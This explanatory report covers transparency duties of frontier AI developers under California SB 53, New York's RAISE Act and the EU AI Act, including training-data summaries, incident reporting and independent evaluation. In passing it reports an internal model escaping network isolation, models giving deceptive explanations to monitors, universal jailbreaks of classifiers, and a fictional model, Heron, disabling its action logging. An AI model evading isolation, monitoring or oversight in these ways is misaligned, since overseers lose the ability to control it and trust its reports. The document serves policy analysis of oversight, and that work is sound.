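# Transparency obligations for frontier AI developers and independent access to non-public information about models

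## What is not public about a frontier model, and who reports on it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples, though each law sets its own threshold for which companies count. These companies hold a lot of non-public information, meaning facts about their models and practices that outsiders cannot find or measure without their help. Transparency obligations are legal or self-imposed duties to release some of this information. Independent access means that someone outside the company examines the information and reports on it.

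In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that frontier models affect users, insurers, investors and policymakers, yet most details of how developers build, test and safeguard these models remain opaque. They propose that independent specialists review this information and publish their conclusions. They do not want developers to publish everything, because they consider some details legitimately confidential and think many mean little without an expert to interpret them. Several authors work for organisations that do this kind of review, so they know the field but also have an interest in the proposal.

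### Three groups of information

**Specifications** describe how a developer built a model. They include the parameter count (the number of numerical values that training adjusts), the architecture (how those parameters are arranged), the training data, and the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out nearly all of these details, including the model's size, hardware, training compute and how the company assembled the data. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models.

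A regulator needs the compute figure to decide whether a model falls under a law that sets its threshold in FLOP. An author or publisher needs the data sources to decide whether to ask for a licence fee or sue. Officials who compare American and Chinese progress, for instance when they set export controls on chips, also want compute figures. Stanford HAI concedes that it cannot fully substantiate its own comparison for recent years because American developers have not reported their compute.

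**Capability findings** are what a developer has learnt about a model's abilities, chiefly from tests of skills such as finding software vulnerabilities or carrying out AI research. Developers publish more about capabilities than about specifications, but the results are hard to use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on their openness and found that they often describe their methods in too little detail for others to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions will tend to score too high, and readers who see only the score cannot tell whether this has happened.

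Results for unreleased models depend even more on the developer's choice. Anthropic published detailed benchmark scores for its Mythos model before release (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*), but a company that keeps a model in-house can usually withhold its scores too. In China, most models have no published safety results even after release. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had one at or before launch. The 857 almost certainly include many models that are not frontier models, so the share among the companies' strongest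 models may be higher. The companies may also have run tests that they did not publish.

A bank or a hospital would use capability findings to decide whether a model is fit for a task. A national cybersecurity agency would want the findings before the model's release, to decide how urgently power grid and telephone network operators must patch their systems.

**Risk data** describe what has gone wrong with a model or could go wrong. They include incidents, safeguard failures, records from systems that monitor a model's behaviour, and details of internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Charnock and colleagues list what outsiders would need to know about internal deployment, including how long models work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of changes to the training pipeline a human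 expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to get a model to fool its monitors.

Much of the monitoring depends on the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Developers often hide this text from users, but their own staff and software can search it for signs that a model is breaking a rule. An outsider who sees only the final answers therefore misses evidence that the developer has.

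Two episodes from the autumn of 2026 show some of what such data contain. In a statement of 18 November, OpenAI said that an internal research model had got past the limits isolating it from outside networks, and that the company had then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October; unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports the dates. In early October, the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning claimed that in many cases developers had put no internal safeguards in place, according to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026). Nobody outside the companies can count those cases. Legislators would need the count to decide whether internal use needs its own rules, and insurers would need it to decide whether to cover a developer and at what price.

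### Four routes out of the company

Information leaves a developer by publication, by confidential filing with a government, by access under contract, or by compulsion or leak.

Developers mostly publish information in three kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. A risk report is a periodic written argument about how much risk the developer's models and practices pose. A system card normally comes out with a release, so a model that is never released may not get one, but a periodic report can cover models that only staff use. Developers also publish incidents at their own discretion. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed more worrying behaviour from its own tests (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning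 AI model behaviors during testing*). Where no law prescribes the content, the company decides what to publish and when.

A confidential filing is a document that a developer sends to a public authority without publishing it. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for model reports that describe, among other things, how the developer has used a model to build or test other models. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither text specifies which facts about internal deployment a developer must disclose. Officials may learn a good deal from these filings, but outside researchers see only what officials pass on.

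A developer can give selected outsiders access to selected material under a contract. The access can be black-box (the evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs) or white-box (the evaluator can inspect or change the model's weights and internal activity). Since 2026, some agreements have also provided for embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer's offices and systems for a period. Outsiders can also be given access to documents and staff. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents and answered its questions in writing and in conversation. Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts as bespoke and rarely seen by the public, and say that developers can substantially influence a review's timing, scope and publication. A favourable review is therefore more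 informative when readers know what the contract allowed the reviewer to see and publish.

Compulsion means that a court, legislature or regulator uses legal power to demand records, whereas a leak requires only an insider who is willing to talk. On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published one such insider account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources. They described internal debates over whether to keep future models for company use only and whether to continue training new ones. They also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes give deceptive explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* includes the companies' replies. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make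 it safe, and OpenAI's said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Neither reply is a denial. A leak of this kind gives the public testimony without the underlying records, so readers cannot judge how typical the reported behaviour is.

### Who does the reporting

A reporting body is an organisation outside the developers that gathers information about models and publishes accounts of it. There are several kinds, and they differ mainly in which of the four routes they can use.

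The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from data sources to whistleblower policies. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Some of that fall may reflect stricter marking, since the team changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when asked also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The index measures disclosure, so a company that documents its models well can score highly even if they are dangerous.

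Epoch AI, a research group that works from public data, tries to estimate what an index can only record as missing. When a developer does not state its training compute, Epoch estimates it from the hardware and how heavily the developer used it, or from the number of operations that a known architecture and dataset would require. If neither method is feasible, it infers compute by comparing the model's benchmark performance with that of models whose compute it knows. Stanford HAI relies on these estimates for its charts. Compute can be estimated this way because training leaves evidence that outsiders can see, such as chips and benchmark scores, whereas a safeguard that failed during an internal test may leave no such evidence.

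An expert panel reviews existing research and judges what it shows overall. The main example is the panel behind the International AI Safety Report. Governments at the first global AI summit, in 2023, commissioned the report as a review of the state of the science, and 27 countries chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. Such a panel has authority and breadth, but its conclusions depend largely on what others have been able to see.

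Government testing institutes examine models directly. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found several ways to bypass the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks (prompting methods that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request), and that the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. Outsiders could not have done this work from the published system cards.

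METR is the best-known non-profit evaluator. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2022 because she thought a neutral third party should develop tests of AI models. It first tested whether a model could copy itself and earn money to keep running, and later whether models could carry out complex tasks without oversight. When TIME profiled it in March 2024, it had 20 employees and had worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its policy director, Chris Painter, told the magazine that the tests were not yet ready to be relied on as heavily as governments and companies intended. METR has no legal power to demand access to anything non-public, so it needs the developer's consent.

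### From the 2023 commitments to the employees' letter

The first joint promises date from 21 July 2023, when seven companies accepted voluntary commitments at the White House. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the commitments, says the companies would work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards. They would also publish a report on each significant new public release, including its safety evaluations, but would disclose dangerous capabilities only as far as they responsibly could. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then released, and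 companies did not have to report on models they kept internal. By March 2024, 15 companies had signed. President Biden had also signed an executive order in October 2023 and said that companies must tell the government about the large-scale systems they were developing and share test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

At a second global summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk and be open about the process. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven signed as current or former OpenAI staff, six of them anonymously, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They wrote that the companies held substantial non-public information about the limits of their models,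 the adequacy of their safeguards and the level of risk, yet had "only weak obligations" to share some of it with governments, "and none with civil society". They added that confidentiality agreements kept staff from disclosing their concerns themselves. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They did not ask for outsiders to have a right of access. According to Computer Weekly, OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a safety committee led by board members and its own safety leaders, and that it also had to protect its technology from disclosures that could help malicious actors.

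## What does the law make developers publish?

In June 2024, employees of frontier developers complained about weak obligations to share information. The industry still relied mostly on voluntary promises at the time. California and the European Union have since brought in laws that require developers to publish some information, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The laws list the subjects a developer must cover but often let the company decide how much detail to give.

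### California's SB 53

California's governor approved the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer, with additional duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

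A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
- applying safeguards in response to those tests
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house
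- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff follow these processes
- managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

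The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The risk that a model will give thousands of patients bad medical advice, one at a time, falls outside this definition, so the developer would not have to publish anything about it.

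Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at these companies, that a developer can be fined for breaking the commitments in its framework. The risk of a fine gives the framework some force, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the commitments general.

The second public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under the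 framework. A system card that contains all this satisfies this requirement.

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless this is mainly for development or evaluation. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, but its framework must describe how it manages internal use in general.

A developer may redact either document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to approve a redaction before publication, so readers can see the reason the company gives but cannot check whether it is good.

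The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report faces no fine under it.

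Outsiders may not know which models the law covers, since companies rarely disclose training compute. The California Legislature anticipated this problem and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether people outside the company could verify them.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text published by the New York State Senate follows California's law almost word for word on what developers must publish. The compute and revenue thresholds, the ten subjects, the transparency report and the grounds for redaction are the same.

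A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while a California framework only has to describe how the developer approaches it. The New York Act's definitions do not specify how much detail is enough. New York can also fine a company up to $3 million for each violation after the first. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York State, but most large commercial models will meet that test.

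The EU AI Act covers many more companies but requires less publication about risk. All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training, according to a Commission statement in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They must have a copyright policy and keep technical documentation for authorities and for the companies that build on their models. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The Act itself does not make them publish the results. Kodama and Chen put the threshold for these further duties at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

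The Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Under Measure 10.2 of its safety and security chapter, signatories publish summaries of their framework and model reports, with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and safeguards. This applies only if, and to the extent that, publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, so a company that doesn't want to publish can argue that it is unnecessary. Signatories may also remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards.

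Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and Kodama and Chen note that companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand information and impose fines since 2 August 2026. A package of amendments delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these powers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

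| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | None for the training summary; 10²⁵ operations for risk duties |
| Revenue threshold | More than $500 million for the fuller duties | Same as California | None |
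| Published policy | Framework on ten subjects | Same subjects, "in detail" | Under the Code, a summarised framework where necessary for systemic risk |
| Published at release | Basic product facts; large developers add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, results, third-party involvement and other steps | Same as California | Training-content summary; under the Code, a summarised model report where necessary for systemic risk |
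| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other law | Same as California | Under the Code, sensitive commercial information and details that would undermine safeguards |
| Explanation of redactions | Character and justification, as far as the reason for secrecy permits | Same as California | No matching duty in Measure 10.2 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

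### A fictional model under all three laws

Suppose a fictional company called Larkspur, with revenue of $2 billion, releases a model called Heron in California, New York and the EU in February 2027. Larkspur has signed the Code and publishes exactly what each law requires.

Larkspur's staff know that its model Heron has 900 billion parameters and took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train. They trained it on crawled websites (including a regional newspaper's archive), a licensed photo library and users' conversations. In tests, Heron broke into a simulated company network in 7 of 20 attempts, below Larkspur's threshold of 10 for serious cyber risk. An outside evaluator had access to the model for five days. During the four months that staff used Heron before release, it twice switched off a tool that logged its actions. It gets drug doses wrong in about one answer out of thirty.

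*Specifications.* A reader in California or New York would learn Heron's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions. The EU summary would add the types of training data, a rough size for each, the main sources, and whether Larkspur used customers' data. None of the three laws would require Larkspur to publish Heron's parameter count, architecture or training compute. If Larkspur described Heron as a frontier model under SB 53, the reader could infer that training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, but not how many more. The EU summary would name the newspaper only if its website were among those from which Larkspur took the most content.

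*Capabilities.* Larkspur would have to summarise its cyber assessment and the result. In California, it would probably be enough to say that Heron stayed below the company's threshold, so readers might not learn that the score was 7 out of 20, how hard the simulated network was, or how much help the model had. Because New York requires detail, the framework would be more likely to state the threshold of 10, but the result would still appear only as a summary. None of the laws requires developers to publish general benchmark scores or the error rate on drug doses.

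*Risks.* The framework would describe how Larkspur says it manages internal use, but not the four months of use before release or the two occasions on which Heron switched off the logging tool. If those episodes met the legal definition of a critical safety incident, Larkspur would have to report them to state officials, who would not publish the report itself. The reader would learn that an outside evaluator was involved, but perhaps not who it was, what it found, or that it had only five days. The EU's summarised model report could add high-level descriptions of the risks and safeguards, including the risk of harmful manipulation, which the American definitions leave out.

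If Larkspur had kept Heron for its own staff, the reader would have only the framework, and it need not mention Heron at all.

### What developers disclosed about training data

Larkspur obeys the law exactly, but real companies also have to interpret loosely worded duties. The best evidence of how they do this comes from their summaries of training data, because California and the EU both require companies to publish them and researchers have compared them.

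California's rule comes from a separate law, AB 2013, which covers anyone who offers generative AI to Californians, whatever the size of the model. From 1 January 2026, developers must post documentation about the data used to train any system released since the start of 2022. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the documentation must include the data's general sources and characteristics, purpose and approximate size. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit also lists the collection period, any cleaning of the data and any use of synthetic data. Developers must also state whether the data include copyrighted material.

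The law calls for a "high-level summary" but does not define how detailed the summary must be, as the news site PYMNTS observed. The law also sets no penalty of its own, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. However, another firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, cites a legislative analysis that says the state can enforce it through existing California law.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted their documentation by the deadline. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compared the three. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. It wrote that the datasets "may include or reference" protected material, so a publisher cannot tell whether they do. OpenAI was similarly vague, while Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item. The study concluded that none of the three was specific enough to protect personal data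 or copyright, or to help anyone press for changes in training practices. The law asks only for a high-level summary, so a company could comply without meeting that standard.

The EU rule is more prescriptive. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content, written to an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The six-page template covers the provider and model, the data sources, and the steps taken to respect limits on text and data mining and to remove illegal content. Providers must separately describe public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. The summary is due when the model goes on the EU market, though providers have until 2 August 2027 for models released before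 2 August 2025.

Even a complete summary would lack detail. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future, a group that campaigned for a stricter template, criticized the Commission for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. Maynard, in *EU AI Act Training Transparency*, needed only three ranks to sort the sizes that companies reported. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that licensed data need less disclosure than other sources. The Commission will not audit the underlying content, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, so a rightsholder who doubts a summary must complain and hope that the AI Office investigates.

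For the first few months, the largest developers ignored the template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduced every passage about the sources of training data in the documentation for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral 3 Large. Each passage was a few lines long. OpenAI's was one sentence listing public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five, which they assessed against 242 measures of transparency and usefulness. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they reported that four had passed and that Microsoft's summary for its Phi model had failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The researchers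 thought that well-funded companies could comply, since small teams such as the Swiss AI Initiative, which develops the open model Apertus, had done so. The comparison is fair on effort, but a company facing copyright suits may have much more to lose by summarising its data than a developer that already publishes them.

Developers published far more summaries once they could be fined. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August 2026. By 2 December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, 64 of them graded. Enforcement does not explain the whole increase, because companies also released many new models in that time, but it probably explains why OpenAI, Google and xAI now publish summaries.

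The grades for content are much less encouraging:

| Developer | Summaries graded by 2 December 2026 | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C or C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |

These grades are the researchers' own reading of the Act, and a regulator could be more lenient, but the specific omissions are harder to dismiss. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. Because the archive changes over time, a publisher could not work out whether its pages were included. The template asks for the website domains that a company crawled, but the lab found no provider that named specific sites. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments,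 and Anthropic's summary contained nothing about scraped domains that would help settle whether it did. Some companies, including Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need to block them.

Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a particular method to filter illegal content, so readers could not tell whether it had used that method for the model described. Google used one document for a whole family of models, even where the models differed significantly. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

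On 2 December, the lab also listed 46 models that it believed should have a summary but for which it could find none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The list is preliminary, and some of the missing summaries may have a lawful explanation. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the lab accepts that Sol may not need its own if it is built on Luna and does not differ significantly from it. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not said how the two models are related.

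Developers' main defence is that the details are trade secrets. PYMNTS cites the law firm Goodwin's analysis that companies regard how they choose and treat training data as core intellectual capital that competitors could copy. xAI sued to overturn AB 2013 shortly before it took effect. Open Future doubts the defence, arguing that the leading developers all train on essentially the same public web, so proper summaries would look nearly identical and mainly confirm what is already widely known. The proportions of a company's data mix may well be valuable, but a competitor would learn very little from the version of a public archive or the name of a crawler.

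A stricter template would still not settle most copyright disputes. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reviewed existing and proposed transparency rules and found that none requires a developer to measure how much a particular work influenced a model's output. The proposals would at least identify the works. A European Parliament report calls for a list of every copyrighted item used in training, and a bill in the United States, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would require a public record of training data, a requirement the Federal Trade Commission could enforce.

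The AI Office has begun pressing companies for summaries they were already required to publish. Shortly before its powers took effect, a Commission official told Soares that the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. On 29 August 2026, it sent binding requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor joined those informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The companies must supply detailed summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, and they can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. On 2 December, the AI Accountability Lab said the AI Office was still investigating the summaries.

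## What do governments receive in confidence, and how much do they pass on?

The fictional company Larkspur could publish everything the law requires without revealing its model Heron's exact score in a hacking test, or that Heron twice switched off a logging tool. Officials might learn both facts. Developers send governments some information because a law requires it and some because they have agreed to, and investigators can demand more. The public sees little of this information, partly because the laws that require developers to submit it also restrict its release.

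### California and New York

Under SB 53, all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment.

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident narrowly. It is any of the following:

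- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

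If thieves copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would generally not have to tell the office. It would also generally not have to report that a model had escaped its test environment and broken into another company's servers, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. It is unclear whether Heron's case would have to be reported. Switching off a logging tool might not count as deception, and Larkspur would be the first to judge whether doing so had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

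A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the reporting form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that later learns more may amend its report, but the law does not require it to. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review their reports.

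Developers must submit the summaries of internal risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries matter most for models that only staff use, which need no transparency report. But the law does not specify what the summaries must contain, so Larkspur might describe Heron's four months of internal use in detail, or write only that it had assessed the risk and found it acceptable.

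Employees are a third source of information. A frontier developer may not forbid staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. Kodama and Chen add that other California law protects all employees in the state who report a suspected breach of a statute. An employee could therefore tell the state about a failure that the company had decided not to report.

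SB 53 exempts the incident reports, the internal-risk summaries and the employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them through a public-records request. The Legislature's stated reason is that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-risk summaries.

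The Attorney General and the office may send incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. This provision does not mention the summaries of internal risk or outside researchers.

The office must also produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The state's register of agency reports lists the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* as first due on 1 January 2027. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on what employees have disclosed. Neither report has to cover the summaries of internal risk.

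If Larkspur did report Heron's two episodes, a reader of the annual report might learn that the office had reviewed two incidents in which a model subverted monitoring. The report would not name Larkspur, and the office would have to leave out anything that compromised trade secrets or security. The figure would still be useful, but readers could not tell whether a low count meant that models rarely behave this way or that companies rarely decide that the behaviour qualifies.

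California might receive fewer reports in future. Its Office of Emergency Services can let developers comply with SB 53's reporting requirements by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, even if that rule doesn't require any report to California.

New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours, according to Kodama and Chen.

### The European AI Office

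The EU's AI Office can obtain the specifications that developers no longer publish. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones, to keep technical documentation and supply it on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must describe the model's architecture, parameter count, training data, training time and training compute. Providers of models with systemic risk must also include their evaluation methods and results.

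Larkspur would therefore have to keep a file recording Heron's parameter count and training compute. The AI Office would see the file only if it asked. The office would at least know that Heron was above the Act's compute threshold, because Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but without confidential business information.

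Companies that have signed the Code of Practice send more without being asked. They give the AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the EU market, and may redact it only where national security law requires. The report covers the company's risk assessment, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office should be able to see in it that Heron succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts. The public gets a summary at most. The deadline depends on a market launch, so California's quarterly summaries may cover internal models for which the AI Office has no report.

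The two systems also differ in which incidents they cover. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code sets fixed deadlines for these reports, which Kodama and Chen describe. The table compares these deadlines with California's.

| Event | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if it meets one of the four definitions | 2 days |
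| Theft of model weights, with nobody hurt | Generally no report | 5 days |
| A death caused by loss of control of a model | 15 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Only if it meets one of the four definitions | 15 days |
| A model deceives its developer's monitors and materially raises catastrophic risk, but causes no harm | 15 days | No separate deadline |
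| Imminent risk of death or serious injury from a critical safety incident | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | No separate deadline |

European reports must also contain more than a short statement. A signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause, and what the company did or recommends doing in response. An official can use them to check whether the fix addresses the cause, whereas California's form may not provide enough information to do so.

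If the filings are not enough, Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

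The Commission first used these investigatory powers in August 2026, when it issued binding requests for training-data summaries and explanations of copyright compliance. The companies should already have published much of this information.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model directly when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after the scientific panel has issued an alert. The Commission can demand access through an API (an interface that lets software send requests to a model) or other technical means, including access to source code. The AI Office could then answer questions that a company's own account leaves open, for example by running a harder hacking test than the one Larkspur summarized.

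The Commission may appoint experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf, provided they have relevant expertise and are independent of any AI provider. An outside research group could in principle qualify, but it would be working for the Commission, which decides whether to evaluate and whom to appoint.

The experts would also have to keep what they learned confidential, because Article 78 binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. It protects trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. Authorities must request only data that are strictly necessary and delete them once they are no longer needed. The article makes an exception where EU trade-secrets law permits disclosure, such as to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, but this exception does not give general permission to publish results.

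Researchers can request Commission documents under the EU's general access rules. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. This is a little more open than California's blanket exemption, because a requester can argue for disclosure. But the EU AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish an annual count of incidents involving general-purpose models, so Europeans may learn less than Californians about how often developers report them.

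### Testing institutes in Britain and the United States

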